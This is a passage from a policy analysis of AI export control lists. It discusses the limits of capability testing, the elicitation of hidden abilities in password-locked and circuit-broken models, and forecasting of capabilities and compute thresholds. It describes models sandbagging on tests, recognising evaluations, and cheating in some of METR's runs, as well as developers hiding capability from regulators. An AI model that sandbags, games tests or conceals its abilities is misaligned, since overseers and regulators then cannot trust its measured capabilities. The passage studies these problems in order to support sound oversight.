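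## Why a capability test gives only a lower bound

Testers with a fixed budget can find a high score for a model, but they cannot confirm that no higher score is possible. A model that writes a working attack on a piece of software during a test has shown that it can. If it fails, the tester has learned only that the model did not produce an attack with that prompt, scaffold and budget.

The same point follows from the definition of capability as C, the best score over all elicitation methods within a budget. Every method e that a tester tries gives a lower bound:

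C(w, T, B) ≥ S(T, w, e)

A tester can show that C reaches a threshold by finding one method that scores at or above it. To show that C is below the threshold, the tester would have to establish that every method the budget allows scores below it, including methods the tester did not think of.

A company that wants to export a model without a licence would have to show that the model is not on the list, and a weak test is more likely to produce the result the company wants. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed a similar incentive with chips by presuming that a factory's advanced chips are listed unless the factory shows otherwise. An AI developer would find such a presumption much harder to rebut, because no measurement comparable to a transistor count shows whether a model is listed.

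### How much a failure proves

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task with one method, and all of them fail. The highest success rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the solution of:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 3%. If the true rate is that high, someone making 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After 1,000 failures, the limit on p falls to 0.3%, and someone making 100 attempts has at most a 26% chance. Testers therefore have to make far more attempts than the attacker they worry about, and even then the result applies only to the method they used.

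Failing a test is still evidence that a model lacks a capability, especially if its score flattens before the token budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as flat if it grew by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On the medical test HealthBench, all six models flattened within the budget that testers normally allow. On a set of short computer security tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A regulator could reasonably put some trust in the medical scores but should treat the security scores as minimums. McFadyen and colleagues warn, however, that a flat curve may reflect their own set-up and that models might score higher with a different scaffold.

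Successes can mislead too, since a model may have memorised the answer, guessed it or cheated. But a tester can examine a success by reading the record and running the task again, which is impossible for a method that nobody has tried.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a model that reliably explained how to build bombs when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after the model's release. This was more a failure of safeguards than a hidden capability, but it illustrates how easily a tester can miss one odd prompt.

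### Hiding a capability on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody can say how much a test missed, because nobody knows the true ceiling. Some researchers have solved this by hiding a capability themselves and then trying to get it back. They know the ceiling, so they can score an elicitation method by the share of the gap that it closes:

recovery = (score after elicitation − score while hidden) ÷ (true score − score while hidden)

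Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. One coding model with 7 billion weights, for example, imitated the poor programs of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to unlock the models without the password.

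Fine-tuning worked well when the researchers had good examples to train on. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When they had no good demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability, provided the model's first attempts were not too poor.

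When the demonstrations were poor, part of the ability stayed hidden no matter how many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds what people can demonstrate. New attacks on encryption are an example, since nobody can demonstrate an attack that nobody has found. Reinforcement learning might still work there, because a recovered key is easy to check.

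### Harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made a more resistant kind of model using circuit breaking. This method retrains a model to push its internal signals away from their original values, in this case whenever the password is missing. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) reports that steering largely failed on these models.

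Tan and colleagues compared four ways of hiding an ability in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. When they had hidden it by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, they could usually restore it by correcting one internal signal at a single one of the layers through which a model processes text. This worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. When they had hidden the ability by circuit breaking, the correction failed at every layer, but they restored the ability completely by feeding the model the internal traces normally left by the password that unlocks it.

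These are strong results, but both techniques rely on knowing what the model looks like when it is answering honestly. Tan and colleagues had that information because they had built the locks, but a licensing officer with an unfamiliar model would not have it.

The best method also depends on the lock. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on the two kinds of locked model from *The Elicitation Game*. The results for the versions based on Mistral's base model were:

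| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| Niyigaba and colleagues' trained method | 52.3% | 57.1% |

A tester who used only worked examples would have underrated the circuit-broken model by more than 30 points, and one who used only fine-tuning would have underrated the password-locked model by almost as much. Writing the start of the answer worked on both, but it reached only 25.4% on the circuit-broken version of Mistral's instruction-trained model, compared with 39.2% for the researchers' own method. Some methods even lower scores. When Niyigaba and colleagues told a larger Mistral model to underperform on a general knowledge test, adding five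 worked examples reduced its score from about 24% to 16%.

Fine-tuning's poor results seem to conflict with the earlier study. But Greenblatt and colleagues also needed far more examples for multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of the difference.

### An auditing game

In those experiments the researchers knew which models had hidden capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team without that knowledge could identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Another team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages.

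In the first phase, the second team had 160 hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and look at the models' internal signals, but could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

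Fine-tuning was much better at removing the sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team couldn't use an improvement as proof of sandbagging.

For a control list, this result is more encouraging than the score of two out of five suggests. An export official wants to know how well the model can perform. It matters little whether an improvement came from undoing a trick or from ordinary training, because a recipient could get the same improvement either way.

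But training worked only when the demonstration came from the test on which the model was underperforming. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, unlocking one ability often unlocked others. The results probably differed because Taylor's first team was trying to defeat the testers. A regulator who wants to rule out a dangerous skill may therefore need a correct worked example of that skill, and for a biological weapon, such an example would be dangerous to share among testing laboratories.

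It is also uncertain how closely password-locked models resemble models that underperform naturally. Taylor and colleagues warn that the locked models may be easier to unlock. Every locked model shows its hidden ability in full when given the right prompt, but some latent capabilities appear only with tools, scaffolds or long runs, which the password experiments were not designed to measure.

### One model, several scores

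In the auditing game, the same team reached a different conclusion about the same model after being allowed to train it, which shows how much access matters. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a developer's servers has even less access than that team had in the first phase, when it could examine the models' internal signals.

The token budget also affects the result. AISI measured one recent model's time horizon on computer security tasks at about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. Another test simulated an attack on a company network that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens, so a laboratory with a limit of 10 million would have reported that every model failed.

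AISI also found that models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. A task that takes a person an hour takes a model millions of tokens, and one that takes a person a week takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones a government cares about most.

Sometimes evaluators have all the runs they need and still cannot agree on how to count them. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was estimating the length of task that the model completes half of the time, and the model had cheated in some of the runs. METR (2026) gave three results:

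| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a control list covered models with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, GPT-5.6 Sol would be unlisted under METR's standard method and listed under the other two. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model does honest work, but it is less clearly right for an export rule, because an attacker may want a model that finds unexpected ways round obstacles.

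A model's score also depends on the feedback testers give it. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam. The extra submissions added 25 points to the score when testers told the models whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. Starace measured scaffold effects of up to 28 points for one model. Given both effects, two competent laboratories could easily disagree about whether a model is over a threshold.

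*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a capability is only a claim about a test configuration unless it includes the elicitation conditions. This is a reasonable standard for scientific papers, and an entry on a control list would have to meet it too.

### Models that recognise tests

As models become more capable, they get better at recognising tests. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models behave differently under evaluation and can imitate weaker systems. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the model may have deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. However, a model that recognises a test will not necessarily underperform on it, and there is little reason to think that most low scores today come from sandbagging.

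The calculation for 100 failed attempts assumed that the attempts were independent. If a model fails because it has recognised the test, all 100 attempts may fail for the same reason, and the tester would learn almost nothing from another 900. A bigger token budget may not help either, since it gives the model more chances to recognise the test. Fine-tuning is a better remedy because it changes how the model behaves in the test, but the tester needs suitable demonstrations and either the weights or permission to train the model.

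A developer could also deliberately make a model underperform on a test. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from regulators. An exporter whose licence depended on a low score would have a similar motive, and could use a password lock to hide the model's ability. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024) mentions the concern that someone might adjust a model to fail particular test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. It recommends active elicitation partly because this makes such tampering harder.

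### What the guidance asks testers to do

METR's guidelines are meant to help a tester estimate what a model could do with moderate further effort, without doing all of that work. The tester first gives the model basic training, suitable tools and the best scaffold available, then works through its failures on a set of practice tasks and sorts them into three kinds.

A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, as when the model refuses on ethical grounds or a bug cuts off the instructions. Testers correct these failures even in the final test, or count them as successes. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Testers try to overcome these on the practice tasks but don't correct them in the final test. METR calls the third kind "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. For example,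 a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but less checking could cause mistakes on other tasks. Testers may either correct these failures or try to fix them on the practice tasks and then accept what remains.

At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score. This second attempt is probably the most useful part of the procedure for a regulator, because it directly tests whether a much better result was easy to reach. If the second team has the same budget and cannot do much better, the first result is more credible, though both teams may have overlooked the same method.

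METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment. It also acknowledges that testers can overestimate a model by treating a real failure as spurious, or underestimate it by treating a spurious failure as real. The procedure should take a small, experienced team up to a month, which is practical for a few leading models a year but hardly for every fine-tuned version that crosses a border.

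AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes a checklist that covers choosing a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test material out of the training data and recording failed experiments. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says that current methods are inconsistent and often do not transfer from one model or task to another. A regulator can turn the scientific part into a standard, but a model's classification could still depend on the skill of the people who tested it.

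### The comparison with chemical laboratories

Chemists have a system for making sure that different laboratories get the same answer. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, sends samples only to laboratories it has designated. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, these must be accredited under a recognised quality standard and keep passing proficiency tests in handling samples, analysing them and reporting the results. In August 2024, thirty laboratories in 25 countries were designated for environmental samples (OPCW, 2024).

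In the proficiency test, a laboratory receives samples from organisers who know what is in them. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes a round with six samples and a 15-day deadline. To keep its status, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and one B over three years. The OPCW can suspend a laboratory that does badly or withdraw its designation.

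Chemists cannot prove that a sample contains no sarin at all, either. A laboratory that finds none has shown only that any sarin present is below the smallest amount its method can detect. But it can measure that limit by adding a known quantity of sarin to a clean sample and checking that the instrument finds it. A negative result then means that the sample contains less than a known amount, and another laboratory can repeat the test.

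Test organisers could do something similar for AI by sending evaluators a mix of locked and ordinary models and grading the evaluators on how much hidden ability they recover. METR already suggests trying out a testing procedure on a password-locked model. A grading scheme like this would expose incompetent evaluators and make results more comparable, and governments could start one with existing methods.

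Testing evaluators on capabilities that researchers have deliberately locked would not give them a detection limit. Sarin that a chemist adds to a sample is the same substance as sarin from a weapons factory, so detecting the first is good evidence that the method would detect the second. A locked capability may respond to different methods from one that nobody has noticed. A chemist can also look for many substances in one analysis, while an evaluator has to choose each task in advance. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that a system with one job has an obvious task to test, a limited range of inputs, and results that others can reproduce. A general-purpose model lacks all three.

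### Budgets, margins and retests

Someone who favours listing can accept that testing never establishes a model's maximum capability and still write a workable entry. The entry would prescribe the tasks, methods and budget, add a margin for what the testers may have missed, and require a new test when methods improve. The exporter would then have to show that the model scored below the threshold under the prescribed conditions, which a laboratory can establish, rather than prove that the model cannot do something.

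This answers the logical problem well. It also fits with other entries on the control list, since a drone's range depends on agreed conditions too. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes a similar recommendation to developers, which is to publish each capability result as a lower bound along with the test conditions.

The margin can be based on measurement where the gap is measurable. In AISI's study, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the recent model's time horizon sixfold. The best models had a horizon of about two hours at the lower limit. Multiplying by six gives 12 hours, reasonably close to the 14 that AISI estimated at the higher limit. A regulator could use such a factor to save money on testing, which matters because small further gains on hard tasks take exponentially larger budgets, according to AISI. The factor would need regular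 revision, since AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra computation.

A margin for methods that nobody has invented is much harder to justify. To suggest a margin, METR measured how much its own elicitation improved older models, but it calls the resulting predictions very approximate and thinks others could probably do significantly better. If officials make the margin very large to be safe, the list will cover many models that pose no danger. With a 14-hour threshold, for instance, a 20-fold margin would cover a model with a measured horizon of only 45 minutes.

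Even a careful classification can become outdated. Suppose the threshold for listing is 50% on a prescribed set of tasks. A model scores 35%, and officials add a margin of 10 points, which brings it to 45% and leaves it unlisted. Six months later, someone publishes a scaffold that adds 20 points to the original score, so the same model can score 55%. If the entry allows testing with any publicly known method, the model is now listed, although neither its weights nor the entry's wording has changed. If the entry allows only the old methods, the model stays off the list, and the test no longer measures what a recipient can do with it.

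Falling prices can have the same effect without any new method. The model in AISI's example would need about 650 million tokens to pass a threshold of 50%. In AISI's tests, $10 paid for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens. An entry with a $10 budget would therefore leave this model out at first, but would cover it after the price of computation had halved four times. Officials could fix the budget in tokens instead, but attackers have budgets in dollars and could use more tokens as prices fell.

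An expiry date on each classification would partly solve this. The entry would also have to protect exporters who tested a model properly and shipped it before a better test method appeared. Otherwise, nobody could know whether an export was lawful. The developer of a closed-weight model can restrict access after a bad retest. But once the weights have gone to a recipient abroad, the export can't be reversed, even if a retest shows it was a mistake. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore recommends testing open-weight models before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

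## Whether new capabilities can be predicted before a model is trained

Retesting helps only once the list has an entry that specifies a task and a score. Drafters of an international list may write that entry years before the transfers it governs, so they need some idea of which capabilities are coming.

There is fairly good evidence that forecasters can predict roughly how much better next year's models will be overall. That evidence does not show that they can predict whether future models will have a particular ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, or when they will have it.

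### Emergent capabilities

Larger language models do better than smaller ones on many tasks, often by a predictable amount. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to exceptions in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it can't be predicted just by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. Scores on tasks that test such an ability stay at the level of random guessing as models grow, then climb well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples of emergent abilities.

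Emergence of this kind would make a control list hard to write, because officials could test this year's models on a dangerous task, find that they all fail, and still not know whether next year's models would fail too.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Exact-match marking gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. When researchers instead measure the probability a model assigns to each correct word, the same models improve smoothly with size.

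Suppose that a task takes ten steps, that every step has to be right, and that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The share of answers that are fully right is then:

share fully right = p¹⁰

| Accuracy per step | Answers fully right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Researchers who mark individual steps see steady improvement down the left column, but if they mark only complete answers, they see scores stay near zero and then rise steeply. The first model would probably look completely incapable, because it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such tasks. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the rise looks more sudden when researchers plot only a few models, since they may miss the middle of the curve.

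### Why a smoother metric does not settle the matter

Accuracy per step may well be the better measure for studying how models learn, but a regulator cares about the complete task. Eight correct steps out of ten do not produce a nerve agent, and an attacker who gets past nine of ten barriers has not reached the target. If the share of complete answers rises from 11% to 60% between two models, the danger has risen by about as much, however accuracy per step changed.

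Schaeffer's argument suggests a way to forecast capabilities. If accuracy per step rises smoothly, a forecaster can extrapolate it and calculate how often a model will complete a whole task. But small errors in the per-step forecast compound over many steps. Suppose the forecast is 95% per step, give or take two points. The model would then complete between 48% and 74% of ten-step tasks, which is still a useful forecast. For 100-step tasks, the range is 0.07% to 4.8%, a nearly 70-fold difference.

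The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, and in real tasks they are not. An agent that notices a mistake can go back and fix it, so it may do better than the formula implies. If the model cannot do one of the steps at all, its success rate on the whole task stays at zero, however good it is at the others. And the forecaster has to know what the steps are, which is possible for a known chemical synthesis but not for an attack that nobody has thought of.

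Smooth metrics can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's stated probabilities, so lower is better. On a multiple-choice test with four options, each correct equally often, one model might always put all its confidence in option A, while another always gives each option 25%. Neither has learned anything about the questions, and both would be right a quarter of the time, the second by guessing. Yet the first has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75, so a researcher who plotted only that metric would record a big improvement where there was no new ability.

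The same paper compares models by pretraining loss (how badly they predict text after the first stage of training) instead of by size. On some tasks, models perform at chance until their loss falls to a tipping point, which remains even when performance is measured with a continuous metric. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the paper therefore redefines an emergent ability as one found only in models with a lower loss.

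The choice of metric probably explains some of the jumps but not all of them. The cause matters less to someone drafting a list entry than the literature suggests, because a score near zero on a complete task is poor evidence of what the next model will be able to do, whether or not the metric produces the jump.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also quotes Lu and colleagues (2024), who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. If they are right, the model size at which an ability seems to appear depends partly on how well the tester prompts.

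### Fine-tuned smaller models as an early warning

Fine-tuning can also move the point at which an ability appears. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this to develop a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They asked whether someone with only models that perform at chance on a task can predict if the next generation will do better.

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task with varying amounts of data. The more capable small models began to succeed after fine-tuning, though they still failed with only a few examples in the prompt. The researchers fitted a curve to show how the point at which the ability emerges shifts with the amount of fine-tuning data, and used it to estimate where the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They checked the method on four standard tests, including one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics,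 where larger open models were already known to have the ability.

In some cases, researchers could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have a given capability. This improves on guessing, and a developer could use it to plan safeguards for its next model. But the method doesn't work in every case, which is a serious limit when a missed capability might be used to make a weapon. It also needs training examples of the task, an obstacle testers also face with biological weapons.

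If a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning brings out the ability in a small model, a recipient of that model with the same budget can already get it. The forecast about next year's model is then partly a measurement of what this year's model can do, and officials who wait for the larger model to show the ability without fine-tuning would add it to the control list late.

### What pretraining loss can forecast

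In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Developers measure the result on text that they kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an illustration. Give the model the first three words, see what probability it assigns to "chocolate", do the same for every other token, and then calculate:

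log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

A model that predicted everything correctly and with certainty would have a loss of 0. Snell and colleagues note that loss is highly predictable from the amount of computation used in training, but that performance on actual tasks is much less predictable.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist published on 22 November 2026 with the company's figures, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

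These losses mean that the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, which is a probability of about 50%. This forecast of overall progress is plausible given what happened at 0.76, but it does not specify which capabilities will appear. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on this scale. "Nobody" is hard to verify, but an official could not infer from a rise from 40% to 47% that new mathematics would come before, say, new poisons.

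The loss itself also departed from its old trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed data for METR on 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

The predicted date depends heavily on which trend the forecaster uses. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes a little under five months at the new rate and 2.7 years at the old one. A forecaster working in January 2026 had good reason to use the old rate.

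It is also unclear how long the new rate will last, because people disagree about its cause. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that the fitted speed-up ranges from about four to ten times, depending on how METR draws the trend. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI used a small set of test text. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and that the delayed gains then arrived together. This explanation fits the timing well, though it rests on public remarks and guesswork. If it is correct, the fall may slow once OpenAI has caught up, but if the cause is AI speeding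 up research, the fall could continue or get faster.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would leave out much of what the model can do, because loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little in loss, so an official who tracked only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

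### Extrapolating from existing models

Forecasters can also extrapolate from the results of successive releases, without considering how the models are made. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index for this purpose. Progress on that index has been fairly regular. Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, describes a roughly straight line for OpenAI's models, with a slope that doubled once in 2024, and a similar line for Anthropic's, with a slope that doubled once in late 2025.

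Techkoll reports that neither this index nor METR's own shows a break in early 2026 like the one in the loss data. A regulator who followed the loss would therefore have disagreed with one who followed either index about whether 2026 was unusual. Researchers at METR suggest, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use additional output, and that progress in this can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes.

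An index is an average, so a particular ability can improve faster or slower than the index does. When Epoch AI examined whether progress sped up after reasoning models arrived, three of its four measures showed an acceleration. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed steady progress that a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Developers' choices about what to train on therefore affect which abilities improve, and outsiders rarely know those choices in advance.

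Trends in time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete, are closer to what a list entry would need, but forecasters have had to revise them considerably. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later update put the doubling time at about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR had mentioned the possibility of a faster trend in its original work, but had only six data points for it.

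AISI also underestimated how fast AI capability in computer security was growing. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the earlier projections. In both cases the forecasters had the direction right but the speed wrong by a factor of about two, which matters a great deal when growth is exponential.

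These lines may also run too high, as Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published for their models' work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes part of the gap to the tasks, since benchmarks tend to use work that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and ordinary research is messier.

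This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of what models will do in an office. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can look for tasks that suit the model, and a successful break-in is about as easy to verify as success on any benchmark task.

### The Zero Energy network

In December 2026 AISI published a result that its own staff had not expected so soon. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI had since been building harder simulations with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with stronger security controls. Its designers worked through the likely threats, put the design through a security review, and did not deliberately leave a way in.

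AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth.

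The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards against computer attacks, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same performance. Nobody was defending the network, and a company with an alert security team would be a harder target. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages, so they do not explain the difference between the models.

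On this one test, the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks like a perfect case of emergence. Other tests of the same two models show something more gradual. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company reports these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
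| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The ten-step arithmetic shows how the two pictures could both be right. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve runs and failed them all, its true rate could have been as high as 22%. AISI's earlier company network took 32 steps. If Zero Energy also took 32 steps, and the steps were independent, raising the success rate per step from about 95% to 99% would raise the overall rate from 22% to 78%. The real steps are certainly not independent, so this shows only that a modest general improvement could have produced the jump.

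It would not have helped anyone predict the date. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". Few organisations were better placed to judge this, since AISI had built the network, had tested many of the leading models and knew that its earlier projections had been too slow.

But both AISI and OpenAI had anticipated the ability itself. AISI built Zero Energy because it thought models might one day break into a hardened network. OpenAI's safety framework had already defined a "Critical" level for computer security, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level.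 By then training had already produced a capable model, so there was time to strengthen safeguards before release but far too little to negotiate an entry on an international control list.

### The speed of listing

Changes to international lists take years even when nobody doubts the danger. The Novichok entries took effect 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. Wassenaar's members normally approve changes once a year, and the United States then took more than a year to adopt some of the 2019 changes. More than eight years passed between the first agreement on the intrusion software entries and the final American rule. The Bureau asked its partners to adopt the entry for geospatial AI software, but they had not done so after three years.

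OpenAI's loss data cover 13 models in about four years, or one every four months on average. At that rate, six or seven models would appear in the time it took to list the Novichoks. The gap between failure and success on Zero Energy was also shorter than the time taken for that listing. METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and according to overfeed.news, GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, on 18 November.

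In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security task a model can complete doubles every eight months. Three months later, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. Over 27 months, the first estimate implies about tenfold growth and the second about 54-fold. Drafters who set a threshold at the start of the process to catch only the most capable models at the end could therefore be wrong by a factor of five purely because they used the earlier estimate.

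One government can act much faster alone, but this leaves other suppliers free to sell. The Bureau listed the geospatial software without waiting for Wassenaar, and the Commerce Department did the same when it imposed its controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Drafters can also avoid predicting a date by writing an entry for an ability that no model has yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists molecules that nobody has made. Governments could have agreed in 2024 on an entry for models that can break into a hardened network unaided, and no model would have met it until one like Astra appeared. OpenAI's definition of its Critical level worked in roughly this way. Such an entry would do no harm before any model met it, but governments that decide by consensus may be reluctant to spend years negotiating over something hypothetical.

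This only works for abilities that someone has imagined in enough detail to write a test. Computer attacks, nerve agents and pandemic viruses have been listed as concerns for years, and someone could draft an entry for any of them now. Such an entry would not cover an ability that nobody had anticipated. General improvement in mathematics and programming makes unanticipated abilities more likely, since it can also improve performance in fields that nobody was testing.

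Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, but not what its model will be able to do. This is the main reason compute thresholds appeal to regulators.

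## Using training compute as a substitute for capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer plans this number before a training run and can add it up afterwards without eliciting anything from the model. In January 2025 the US government set a training compute threshold in control list entry 4E091, and the European Union and California use similar thresholds in their AI laws. If training compute is a good enough guide to what a model can do, officials can list models without describing their capabilities.

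### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security derived the 6 in its technical notes to 4E091. When a token passes through the network, each weight is used in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes another four operations per weight.

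A model with one trillion weights therefore reaches 10²⁶ operations at:

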